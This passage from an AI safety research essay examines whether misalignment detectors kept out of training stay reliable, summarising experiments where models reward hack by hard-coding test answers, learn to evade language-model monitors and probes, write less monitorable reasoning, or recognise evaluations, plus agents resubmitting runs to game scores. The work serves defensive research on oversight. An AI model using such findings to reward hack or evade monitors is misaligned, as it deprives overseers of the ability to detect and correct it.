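If training reduces the behaviour, there are fewer true cases for measuring recall. Wehner and Fritz's most effective method reduced toxic answers from 23 to 11 on 100 prompts. If a detector catches 8 of those 11 cases, its recall is 73%, but the 95% interval runs from 43% to 90%. To collect 100 true cases, a developer would need about 900 answers at the lower rate, compared with about 435 before training.

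The cases that remain after training may also be harder to detect. Suppose that before training there are 80 obvious cases, of which the detector catches 95%, and 20 subtle ones, of which it catches 45%. Overall recall is 85%. If training removes 70 of the obvious cases and none of the subtle ones, recall on the remaining 30 falls to about 62%, although the detector performs as well as before on each kind. Reporting recall separately for each kind would show that the detector had not got worse, and so would testing it on the same fixed texts before and after training.

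A related mistake is to hold constant a variable that the treatment itself changes, which is the subject of *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026). Suppose a developer compares only answers of similar length in the two runs. If the suspected ingredient made deceptive answers shorter, and short answers are harder to detect, this would remove part of the damage the developer was trying to measure. It is safer to match the runs on things settled before training, such as the prompt.

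Training can also make the labels less accurate. Suppose a text monitor supplies them, and after training it flags only 60 of 100 true cases because the model has learned to write less suspiciously. If the reserved detector catches 54 of those 60 but only 10 of the other 40, its measured recall is 90% and its real recall is 64%. Those 10 cases also count as false positives because the monitor labelled them clean. Wehner and Fritz used the same outside toxicity classifier throughout, which avoids differences between versions of the monitor, but a fixed monitor can still make more mistakes when the text changes. Labels based on what the model did, such as whether its code passes tests it hasn't seen, are more reliable. People should check a sample of the other labels.

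Sometimes the saved prompts stop bringing out the behaviour after training. The training data may have included similar prompts, or the model may recognise them as a test. The developer should therefore keep a second set of prompts from the same sources and use it only after training. If they need new prompts to bring out the behaviour in the new model, they should run those through the old model too. Otherwise, they would be comparing the detector's performance before and after training on different prompts.

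### Why refitting doesn't restore the reserved detector

Refitting needs labelled examples, so the new probe may detect the planted lies it was trained on but miss a kind of deception that nobody has labelled. The original probe might have had the same weakness. But if it could detect unfamiliar deception, success on familiar examples doesn't show that the new probe can too.

The refitted probe is also a different detector from the one originally reserved. The developer fitted it after seeing the original fail, and the labels, examples and settings they chose may reflect what they hoped to find. To use it as evidence, they have to set its threshold and test it on new cases. They also have to keep it out of further training, because a probe fitted to the current model is a more accurate target than the old one.

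## What before-and-after comparisons have found

In 2026, researchers at Aether Research, an AI safety group, ran an experiment close to the design described above. They trained a model against one detector, kept five others out of training, and ran a control with no detector in the reward. The remaining evidence is less direct and comes from a small study of toxicity probes and from OpenAI's measurements of how well monitors can follow its models' written reasoning.

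### Training against one detector and watching the others

The Aether researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on short programming problems. The reward depended on whether the code passed a public test. A program can pass such a test by hard-coding the expected answer. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. In runs where the model never reward hacked, its task score levelled off at about 60%, so hacking earned more reward than solving the problems as intended.

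Four of the detectors were language-model monitors. The researchers used two models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-chat, each once with only the monitored model's output and once with its reasoning as well. On example solutions, Claude 3 Haiku, the weaker monitor, had an AUROC of 0.90 and DeepSeek-chat had 0.99. The researchers also fitted two linear probes to the original model, one using honest and hard-coded solutions to the same kind of problem and the other using deception in other material.

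In each run, one detector's suspicion score reduced the reward, and the researchers only recorded the other detectors' scores. They used the mean score of cheating answers to measure evasion and d′ to measure degradation.

The researchers passed the trained model's text through a frozen copy of the original model and ran the probes on the copy's activations, not the trained model's own. A probe could therefore get worse only because of what the trained model wrote, and a penalty based on a probe could only reward changes in the text. The experiment doesn't test whether a model would learn to change its activations, which is the failure that critics of training on probes worry about most.

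*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* suggests that new text alone can break a probe because probes rely on the text, even though they are meant to look past it. The paper tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias after removing text that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts or written reasoning. AUROC fell by between 0.08 and 0.38, depending on the setting. A developer who reads the finished model's own activations would have to deal with this weakness as well as the drift that Duan measured.

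### Spillover in both directions

Most of the detectors degraded slightly even in the control runs. The researchers think this happened because the model cheated more as training went on, which changed the text given to the detectors. They subtracted this loss from the other results, and the table shows what remained.

| Detector penalised in training | Effect on held-out detectors |
|---|---|
| Weak language-model monitor | The probes degraded |
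| Strong language-model monitor | Most other detectors got better at separating cheating from honest answers |
| Probe | All the language-model monitors degraded strongly, perhaps more than the other probe |

Spillover ran both ways between text monitors and probes. The researchers say they could not have predicted even the direction of these effects. They also can't explain why a penalised detector sometimes degraded less than detectors not used in the training.

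The results for evasion were somewhat different. A model that learned to get low scores from the weak monitor in one configuration usually got low scores from it in the other too. Training against language-model monitors led to mild evasion of the probes. Training against the probes seemed to lead to evasion of the language-model monitors less often, but the error bars were wide.

The apparent benefit of penalising the strong monitor calls for some caution, because the main averages include only runs in which the model cheated on more than 10% of problems at some point. Some filter like this is necessary, since measuring recall requires true cases, but it selects runs by an outcome of the training. The strong monitor was so hard to fool that the model began cheating only when the penalty was very low. The strong-monitor runs that passed the filter may therefore have put little pressure on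 any detector.

The researchers also estimated how far a held-out detector's score falls for each point lost by the penalised one. In one example, the penalised weak monitor's mean score for cheating answers drops from 0.90 to 0.80 and a held-out probe's drops from 0.80 to 0.789, a ratio of 0.11. When the strong monitor was penalised, the ratio for the weak monitors was about 1 or higher. A model that can fool a good monitor can probably fool a poor one that reads the same text. But the strong monitor's score often fell only from 1.0 to 0.9, so the estimate is weak evidence about a model that fooled it completely.

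### When a new threshold helps

Across the runs, the detectors' mean scores for cheating answers tended to fall together more than their d′ values did. If this pattern is real, a held-out detector is more likely to be evaded than degraded, and a developer could recover much of its usefulness by resetting its threshold after training. The researchers are unsure how seriously to take the result.

This remedy failed badly in one run, in which the researchers penalised the weak monitor that read both reasoning and output. By the end of the run, the detectors had failed in different ways.

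| Detectors | Scores for cheating answers | Scores for honest answers | Ability to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak monitors | Fell to about zero | Also low | None |
| Strong monitors | Stayed high | Rose | Reduced |
| Probes | High | Rose to the same level | None |

For the strong monitor that read reasoning and output, d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25 and AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810. If its scores were normally distributed with equal spread, recall at a 1% false positive rate would have fallen from about 92% to 14%. These percentages are rough because a language model's scores from 0 to 10 will not follow that distribution closely.

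The strong monitor still gave cheating answers suspicion scores at least as high as before, but it now scored honest answers higher too, because the model had started to write them in much the same style as its cheating ones. If the whole loss in performance came from honest answers scoring higher, the old threshold would still catch about 92% of the cheating but would wrongly flag about 57% of honest answers. Raising the threshold enough to remove these false alarms would let most of the cheating through.

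The detectors that degraded tended to do so gradually, so a measurement partway through training could have caught the decline. The researchers warn against relying on any single estimate. They used one starting model and one environment, and spread a few dozen training runs over many combinations of detectors. Many of the intervals are wide. In future work they may switch to a simpler measure, the percentage of runs in which a held-out detector fails to catch the cheating model at the end of training. This measure is closer to what a developer with a reserved detector wants to know.

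### Toxicity probes after two kinds of training

Wehner and Fritz tested whether probes still work after training that uses other probes for the same property. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, respond to toxic online comments, using a version without alignment training. A separate text classifier labelled each response as toxic or not. The probes read the trained model's activations, so the results include changes in both text and activations.

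The first set of experiments used preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. The original model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments. A scorer (the text classifier, a single probe, or the average of ten probes) marked the least toxic response as preferred and the most toxic as rejected. 70% of the resulting pairs went into training.

The second set used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to imitate the toxic comments. Two of the three runs added a penalty equal to a probe's estimate of the probability of toxicity, and the third had no penalty. When there were ten probes, training rotated through them one at a time.

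After each run, Wehner and Fritz tested the probes used in training, two held-out probes, and two probes refitted on the new model. All the values below are AUROCs, except the toxicity rates.

| Method | Source of the toxicity signal | Toxic answers | Training probes | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Text classifier | 11% | None used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
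| Preference training | One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference training | Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning | None | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning | One probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning | Ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Contrary to the usual expectation, probes in the preference experiments did worst after training that involved no probe and best after training that used ten. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model to match a probe's preferences favors keeping the features the probe reads, whereas training it with a text classifier does not.

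When the probe is used may matter just as much. In preference training, the probes ranked the original model's responses once, before training began. Changing its activations during training could not help the model, because the probes never scored the new ones. In fine-tuning, the penalty applied to the current activations at every step, so the model could lower the score by changing its activations without changing what it wrote.

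The fine-tuning results fit this account, though only weakly. When the penalty came from one probe, AUROC fell by 0.032 for the training probes and 0.010 for the held-out probes, compared with the run without a penalty. Wehner and Fritz think the scores fell but toxic answers mostly still ranked above the others, so a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy. They don't report the recall figures at the old and new thresholds that would confirm this.

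### How much the toxicity figures can support

Besides the single seed, the number of test cases may limit these results. Wehner and Fritz measured toxicity rates on 100 prompts but don't say how many answers they used to calculate the AUROCs. If they used the answers to those same 100 prompts, the AUROC of 0.866 depends on about 11 toxic answers. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, would then be about 0.07 by a standard formula.

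On that assumption, the gap between 0.866 and 0.994 for the held-out probes is 0.13, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.14, so it could be chance. The gap between 0.770 and 0.992 for the refitted probes is 0.22, with a margin of about 0.17, so it is harder to attribute to chance. None of the differences between the fine-tuning runs exceeds its margin. These margins account only for the choice of test answers, and another seed could change the results further.

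The labels are a second problem, because the same text classifier supplied the training signal in the first row and decided which answers counted as toxic in the test. If the model learned to write toxic answers that the classifier misses, the low values in that row could reflect worse labels rather than worse probes.

The study also has no preference run with randomly chosen pairs, which would show how much this kind of training changes probes by itself. The fine-tuning experiments do have a suitable control, and in those the effect on held-out probes was tiny. All the probes were trained to detect the same property in the same layer, with labels from the same classifier, though their weights differed considerably, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). Even so, a probe that still works after training on another probe of the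 same kind has passed an easier test than a reserved detector of a different kind would face.

### From outputs to written reasoning

Many developers hope to protect their monitors of written reasoning by training only on outputs. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* tested this in three environments, each of which rewarded correct answers and penalised some property of the output. The experimenters checked for the same property in the reasoning with a monitor that never affected the reward. Penalising the output also made the property harder to find in the reasoning, which the experimenters call feedback spillover.

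*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* tested two changes to training that were meant to keep the output penalty from spilling over into the reasoning. In two of the three environments, these changes made the reasoning easier to monitor with no loss of task performance. In the third, they reduced the training reward, and combining them brought it close to zero. The paper concludes that output-based training generally causes spillover. Three environments are weak support for "generally", but they are enough to refute the assumption that reasoning stays readable if no grader sees it.

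Spillover can also help other detectors. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) added a training stage that increases the mutual information between a model's reasoning and its output, meaning how much a reader can learn about the output from the reasoning. In three model organisms whose reasoning had become less informative, this recovered most or all of the loss. In models without such damage, it helped both reasoning monitors and activation probes predict unsafe behaviour more accurately. The objective doesn't use a monitor's verdict, so the training doesn't directly reward a model for fooling one. A developer who trains for monitorability would still want another detector to confirm that the extra information in the reasoning is true.

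### How OpenAI measures monitorability

In its 2025 work on monitoring coding agents, OpenAI found that strong supervision applied directly to written reasoning can teach a model to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenAI therefore aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure directly on the chain of thought, and to keep measuring how much a monitor can learn from it. This aim does not guarantee that the reasoning is free of such pressure, since some of OpenAI's graders had accidental access to it, as described earlier.

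Guan and colleagues define monitorability as whether a monitor can predict a given property of a model's behaviour from what it reads. The reasoning can omit steps that the monitor can fill in. For example, a model that multiplies large numbers without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4 is still easy to follow. Monitoring fails if the reasoning leaves out something the monitor needs, or includes it in a form the monitor can't interpret.

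The tests come in three types. Some change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint to a question, and check whether the monitor can tell if the change influenced the answer. Others check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took on a problem with few possible solutions. The rest check whether it can identify a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

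OpenAI summarises the results with a measure called g-mean², which in its simplest form is recall multiplied by the share of clean cases that the monitor passes. A monitor with 80% recall that passes 90% of clean cases scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. The measure depends on the monitor's verdicts, so it can't distinguish evasion from degradation. In the earlier example where the scores of true and clean cases both fall by 1, g-mean² would drop from 0.74 to 0.37 even though d′ stays at 3.

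### A fall in monitorability that was noise

During one large reinforcement learning run, OpenAI's sandbagging test seemed to show monitorability falling at later steps. The test compared the model's answers with and without a reason to answer wrongly. The researchers sampled each problem 30 times under each condition and kept the problems on which wrong answers were more common when the model had the reason.

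The model had largely stopped responding to the reason. Even when there is no real effect, about half the problems will show a small positive one by chance. If a model gives the answer in question half the time in both conditions, the rates in 30 samples of each will typically differ by about 13 percentage points. The monitor's score therefore fell because it missed sandbagging that had never happened.

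Guan and colleagues fixed this by using 60% of the samples to decide whether a problem shows a clear effect and the other 40% to calculate the monitor's result. Using the same samples for both would favour problems that had passed by luck and make their effects look too large. OpenAI reports a result only if at least 10% of problems qualify. Under the new rule, fewer than 10% of the test's problems qualified from about step 600 onwards, and the apparent decline disappeared from the reportable results. A developer checking a reserved detector could make the same mistake whenever training removes most of the true cases.

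### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, says the model is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The results below, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), come from tests that did not encourage either model to avoid detection. GPT-5.6 Sol was the monitor for both models.

| What the monitor read | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
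|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most reasoning lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | Lower at most output lengths |

Most of the loss in the reasoning-only tests came from Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes almost none. When OpenAI compared longer reasoning of similar length, the gap largely closed in three test environments. It remained in two others, where a change in the situation influenced Astra's answers but Astra gave a plausible explanation in its reasoning without mentioning the change.

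Matching by length helps locate the cause, but it makes Astra look better than it is in use, because shorter reasoning is part of what changed. When each model ran at medium effort and wrote as much as it normally would, Astra scored lower in almost every environment.

Some of the improvement in the actions-only tests is real. In two environments, Astra's final answers more often mentioned the information that had influenced them. In another, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra hid them less well, so the monitor caught it more often. OpenAI says Astra showed no less intent to conceal. Other gains came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. A rise in a detector's score, like a fall, can therefore have several explanations.

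OpenAI also measures controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as writing it only in lowercase. It treats high controllability as an early warning because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might be able to do so for other purposes. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens (pieces of text) long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%.

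Astra's controllability increased during reinforcement learning, whereas in an earlier study, reported in The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* (2026), such training reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, but is fairly confident that no significant pressure came from directly grading the reasoning. Pressure on the outputs could still have affected the reasoning indirectly, a possibility that the system card's discussion of causes does not address.

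### What Astra's results leave open

Astra and Sol are different models, so their comparison has no control run. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. OpenAI is quite confident that this architecture did not cause the change in controllability, but does not make the same claim about monitorability as a whole in the system card. The choice of monitor could matter too, since Sol may follow its own style of reasoning more easily than Astra's.

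The decline also affects how to read some of Astra's better results. OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 real coding tasks in a simulation, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. If the monitor caught slightly less than half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's, it would produce the same gap even if Astra behaved no better. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's tests suggest that highly destructive actions can usually be recognised without the reasoning, and monitors that read only actions did better on Astra.

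The doubt is greater for milder flags, which fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. These included deception and concealed uncertainty, where a monitor may need to see the reasoning to tell an intentional act from an honest mistake. A 30% relative drop in the monitor's recall would be enough to explain the fall. Planting known cases of each kind in both models' transcripts would show how much recall had changed.

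OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that four outside organisations signed agreements that month to assess OpenAI's models from within the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert safeguards could be detected, and plans to publish its conclusions.

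### Why the results differ

The main differences in design are as follows.

| | Aether Research | Wehner and Fritz | OpenAI's Astra comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The detector in the reward | The source of the toxicity signal | The whole model |
| Control without a detector in training | Yes | Only in fine-tuning | No |
| What the tested detectors read | Text, or an unchanged model's activations | The trained model's activations | Reasoning, actions or both |
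| Measure | Mean score and d′ | AUROC | g-mean² |

All three studies found at least one detector that performed worse although nobody had trained against it, assuming the toxicity result isn't due to noise or labels. They also all found detectors that held up or improved. Aether's results and Wehner and Fritz's interpretation both suggest that a detector's scores can shift more than its ability to separate cases. OpenAI's aggregate measure can't test this, but in its analysis of one coding environment, OpenAI attributes much of the difference at short reasoning lengths to where the monitor draws the line between suspicious and acceptable.

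The results that appear to conflict most are those on probes. Penalising a probe damaged other detectors in the Aether experiment, but held-out probes still worked well after Wehner and Fritz used probes to choose preference pairs. This may be partly because the damage in the Aether experiment was mainly to text monitors, which Wehner and Fritz did not test. They used a text classifier only to supply training signals and labels. A probe could keep working after training on a similar probe even if every text monitor got worse.

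The incentives also differed. Aether's environment rewarded the model for cheating, so a model that learned to cheat while looking less suspicious could get both parts of the reward. The preference training didn't reward toxic answers, and the easiest way to do well on the probe was to write fewer of them. The reinforcement learning also let the model try new answers throughout training and rewarded any that scored well, while the preference pairs stayed fixed.

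Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the toxicity experiment with several seeds, an independent set of labels and a held-out text monitor. If training on probes degraded the monitor but not the held-out probes, the type of detector would be the more likely explanation. If neither degraded, the next step would be to add a reward for toxic answers and see whether degradation appeared.

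## What happens when developers act on the detector's verdicts

In the Aether and toxicity experiments, a detector's score affected how training changed the model's weights. A reserved detector's score shouldn't be used this way, but developers still have to act on the result. They might release the model, discard it, or change the training and try again, and some of these responses come close to training on the detector.

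### Why validation differs from training

In March 2025, MacDermott used a simple example to argue for validation, which means using a detector only to accept or reject finished models. In it, a developer has a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce aligned models. The detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. It is easy to fool, because a small change in weights can turn any misaligned model that fails into a misaligned model that passes.

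Suppose the developer picks an idea at random, trains a model, checks it once at the end and discards it if it fails. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be aligned and 900 misaligned. The detector would pass 90 of the aligned models and 90 of the misaligned ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. The developer would train about 5.6 models on average to get one that passes (1/0.18).

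The developer could also add a penalty for failing the detector to the training itself. MacDermott expects this to turn misaligned models that fail into misaligned models that pass, because the change required is so small. If all 900 misaligned models pass, only about 10% of the models that pass are aligned, and the detector no longer helps the developer identify them.

In the first case, it does no harm that the detector is easy to fool, because discarding a model doesn't change its weights and the next attempt doesn't start from the failed model. The 50% follows mathematically from the assumptions, but the 10% is MacDermott's best guess about what training would do.

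### Why the current miss rate matters

The calculation depends on the detector's miss rate on models like the one it is checking. Suppose training has changed the models so that 40% of misaligned ones now pass. The detector then passes 360 misaligned models along with the 90 aligned ones, and the chance that a passing model is aligned drops from 50% to 20%. The developer might mistake this for progress, because it now takes only 2.2 attempts on average to get a model that passes.

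The general rule is Bayes' rule in its odds form:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × (share of aligned models that pass / share of misaligned models that pass)

The odds before the check are 1 to 9. The original detector multiplies them by 9, giving even odds, and the weakened one multiplies them by 2.25, giving 1 to 4. *calibrating alignment evals* similarly notes that a 97% pass rate on an evaluation means something very different if the test's sensitivity is 60% rather than 99%.

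Developers can estimate the miss rate from model organisms, but a small set leaves the estimate very uncertain. If 3 out of 30 misaligned organisms pass, the 95% Wilson interval for the miss rate runs from about 3.5% to 26%. With the other numbers unchanged, a passing model's chance of being aligned could be anywhere from 28% to 74%.

### When the attempts are related

The 50% figure also assumes that each attempt is an independent draw from the list. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, calls this "very unrealistic". Several runs may differ in only a few settings, and even ideas that look unrelated tend to come from people who talk to each other. If one idea fails because nobody yet understands the problem, the others will probably fail too. So each failure should lower the developer's estimate of the base rate, the share of attempts that produce an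 aligned model.

Suppose the developer thinks that either 20% of their ideas work or none do, and that the two are equally likely. The average chance that an idea works is still 10%, and a pass on the first attempt still means a 50% chance of alignment. A pass after many failures means a much lower chance of alignment.

| Failures before the first pass | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
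|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 3% |

A developer who keeps trying until a model passes will end up with an aligned model about 35% of the time. If they make at most three attempts, 48% of the models that pass are aligned, but 57% of the time nothing passes. The detector is equally accurate in both cases, but a long series of failures makes it more likely that none of the developer's ideas work, in which case every pass is a mistake.

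The reply recommends using failures to decide which ideas to abandon, rather than continuing to draw from the same list. This is sensible, but it lets the detector's verdicts influence how the developer trains the next model.

### Revising a model that failed

Few developers would discard an expensive model that fails and pick another idea at random, because it is cheaper to train the failed model a little more until it passes. But if misaligned models that pass are only a small change away, the extra training is likely to produce one. Of the 820 models that fail in MacDermott's example, only 10 are aligned. If the extra training changes only the verdict, a revised model that passes has a 1.2% chance of being aligned. When the models that passed the first time are included, the chance that a passing model is aligned is back to 10%.

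Revision can also remove the problem. A revised model that passes is as trustworthy as a fresh one only if revision fixes about as many models as it merely gets past the detector. The developer can't tell from the detector's verdict which of the two has happened.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an April 2025 essay, proposes a more careful kind of revision. Developers audit a model at several points during fine-tuning, using many methods. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary and try again. The cause might be a badly designed reward or a batch of mislabelled data. Fixing it doesn't involve the detector's score, so this approach should be less likely to produce a model that fools the detector than training until the model passes.

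Some pressure remains, as the essay acknowledges. It suggests that a developer with excellent versions of all its proposed detectors could plausibly go through the loop thousands of times without doing much damage. With only two or three detectors and some bad luck, a handful of attempts could produce a misaligned model that passes them all. These are informal judgements, and nobody seems to have measured how many attempts a developer can safely make.

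*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists several responses to misbehaviour such as reward hacking that seem safer than penalising whatever a classifier flags. One is to repair the task so that the model can no longer cheat on it. *v and v takes on pacing the frontier* quotes a proposal of this kind from Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation. Researchers would fix every exploitable flaw in the training tasks of earlier models, then train a new model on the repaired tasks and see whether reward hacking disappears.

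Developers can also respond to a failed test by adding training examples that resemble it. A commenter on *Broadening the training set for alignment* says that Anthropic did something like this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and that the model became better at recognising evaluations. The comment is weak evidence, but a model that recognises the test can pass it without behaving better elsewhere.

According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, whether the next attempt succeeds depends partly on how far back the developer rewinds and how much they learned from the failure. But the more trainers learn from a reserved detector's results about what went wrong, the more they also learn about what the detector responds to. One way around this is to use the reserved detector to raise the alarm and other detectors to diagnose the problem.

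### Searching for a better score

Automated research lets developers try many related ideas quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked in parallel on each problem and tried between 44 and 221 methods. They could read each other's scores and extend each other's code. The rules barred them from training on benchmark data, so this is still selection, but every attempt builds on the scores of earlier ones.

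The results are encouraging for MacDermott's side. For all ten problems, the best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. But the main target models had only about 2 to 7 billion parameters, and public benchmarks can measure the problems tested. A detector for concealed misalignment might not stay as reliable.

Chen and colleagues used the unseen benchmark to choose among the leading methods for some further experiments, and from then on treated it as a validation set for that choice. Their test was an audit with Petri, which they had not used to select anything. A developer that uses a reserved detector to choose among models likewise needs something else to test the one it chooses.

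Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. The researchers found this and other cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs and excluded those runs. Rerunning a reserved detector could let a misaligned model pass by luck, just as testing many bad models can. The developer should therefore count the first valid result and decide beforehand what would justify a rerun.

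Taking the highest score is riskier than accepting the first model above a threshold. Suppose 1% of misaligned models happen to have a flaw that gives them a perfect score, and no other model gets one. In MacDermott's example, these flawed models make up 5% of the models that pass. But a developer who trains 100 models and picks the highest scorer has about a 60% chance of picking a flawed one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise lists selection among finished outputs as a setting where pursuing a score too hard makes it a worse guide to quality.

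Selection becomes training when the developer feeds the selected outputs back into the model. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested this on model organisms. Each organism wrote several answers per prompt, a separate reward model selected among them, and the experimenters fine-tuned the organism on the selection. Some organisms had emergent misalignment, a broad tendency to misbehave that can follow from narrow training. Their misalignment fell in 15 of 20 runs, but only by 0.5 percentage points on average. Sycophancy increased. A developer who filters training data this way with a reserved detector is training on the detector, even if its score never appears in the reward.

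### Low base rates and weak detectors

Validation helps most when some ideas work and others don't. MacDermott concedes that it helps little if aligned models are very rare and detectors are poor. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* adds that a developer can sometimes do better by training on a detector than by discarding the models that fail it, because training may raise the base rate of aligned models. In the original example, training that made the detector useless would have to produce aligned models more than 50% of the time to be the better choice. Discarding models is also expensive, since 5.6 attempts would cost about $56 billion at the reply's example figure of $10 billion per run.

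Developers can also compensate for weak detectors by using several. If the errors are independent, each detector multiplies the odds again, and seven of the weak detectors above would raise the 1% to about 56%. The benefit shrinks quickly if the detectors miss the same models. The table adds a second detector to the original example. This detector also passes 90% of aligned models, independently of the first.

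| Share of misaligned models passed by the first detector that also pass the second | Chance that a model passing both is aligned | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 90% | 11.1 |
| 50% | 64% | 7.9 |
| 100% | 47% | 5.8 |

In the last row, the second detector makes things slightly worse, because it rejects some aligned models and catches nothing new.

Two probes trained on the same layer and examples are likely to share many errors. A probe and a text monitor may share fewer, though Aether's results show that pressure on one kind of detector can damage the other. The developer can estimate the overlap by running both detectors on misaligned organisms and counting how many pass both. This takes many organisms, because even if none of 59 independent organisms passes both, the joint miss rate could still be as high as 5% (the middle row of the table).

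### Checking during training

A single check at the end finds a problem only after the developer has paid for the whole run. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that checking earlier also helps because a weaker, partly trained model may be unable to fake a test that the finished model could pass easily. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, wants developers to use interpretability to monitor for misalignment during training. He expects more capable models to get better at acting aligned, but not necessarily at avoiding thoughts about doing so. Earlier checks can also show that the detector is failing, since some detectors in the Aether experiment got worse gradually.

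If trainers see the detector's score at every checkpoint (a saved version of the model from partway through training), they can adjust the data after each bad score or release whichever checkpoint passes. With five checkpoints, a misaligned run has up to a 41% chance of passing at least once, compared with 10% for a single check.

A stop-only rule would prevent this. The developer fixes the dates and threshold of each check in advance, and a referee runs the detector. If the model passes, training continues as planned and the trainers see no score. If it fails, the run ends, and nobody may release or continue training any earlier checkpoint from that run. Nobody appears to have tested such a rule on a reserved detector, so the case for it is theoretical.

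Under this rule, a misaligned model has to pass every check instead of one. Suppose the detector is equally accurate at each of three checks, which happen a third of the way through, two thirds of the way through and at the end. The result depends on how often the checks make the same mistakes.

| Access to the detector | What a result can change | Chance that a passing model is aligned | Main weakness |
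|---|---|---|---|
| One check at the end | Release or discard | 50% | The developer pays for every failed run in full |
| Three scheduled checks, stop-only | Continue or stop | 50% if all three always agree, 99% if their errors are independent | False alarms may end up to 27% of aligned runs |
| Free access | Anything, including the training data | About 10% if revisions change only the verdict, higher if they fix the cause | The detector can't show which of these happened |

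Even if the extra checks always agree with the first, they save money because failed runs stop a third of the way through. Getting a pass would then cost about as much as 2.5 full runs instead of 5.6. But the early checks can't catch misalignment that develops later, so the final check is still necessary.

False alarms limit how many checks are worth scheduling. Redwood Research, discussing how to gather convincing evidence of misalignment, warns that enough optimisation pressure might make any model look misaligned. Similarly, someone who could add checks at will could stop almost any run, so neither the people who want to stop the run nor those who want to finish it should be able to change the schedule.

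Trainers still learn something from a stop, because they know roughly when the model failed. If they can make small changes and restart as often as they like, the stop-only rule gradually gives them unrestricted access to the detector. The developer should set a maximum number of restarts before the first run and count every restart as another attempt, even one that follows a suspected false alarm.

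## Setting a limit on queries

Repeated checks can wear out both the reserved detector and the set of test prompts on which it scores the model. Statisticians have worked out how quickly a fixed set of test cases loses its value when people repeatedly use the results to decide what to do next. A developer can use their work to set a numerical query budget, which is a limit, set in advance, on the number of queries or on the information they release. Their work is much less useful for estimating how quickly the detector itself loses its value.

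### How repeated use misleads

Suppose a developer scores a model on 2,000 prompts, tries a small change to the training data, and keeps the change if the detector flags fewer answers. Some changes will help only because they happen to suit these 2,000 prompts. If the developer keeps all of those changes, their effects add up, and the final model looks better on these prompts than it would on new ones. This is called adaptive overfitting, and it can happen to an honest developer who never sees the prompts.

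*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a contestant in a machine learning competition could do this on purpose. The contestant has to predict 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels and submits random guesses, each of which scores about 50%. The contestant then keeps the submissions that scored above 50% and takes their majority vote on each label. Every kept submission is right slightly more often than it is wrong, so the vote scores higher than any of them. By a standard approximation, 400 random submissions bring the score to about 57%, but the contestant would still get 50% on new cases.

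The harm comes from choosing later questions based on earlier answers. If an analyst fixes every question before seeing the data, the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that this no longer holds once the analyst adapts. If the analyst sees the exact average each time, the number of cases may have to grow in proportion to the number of questions.

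### Thresholdout

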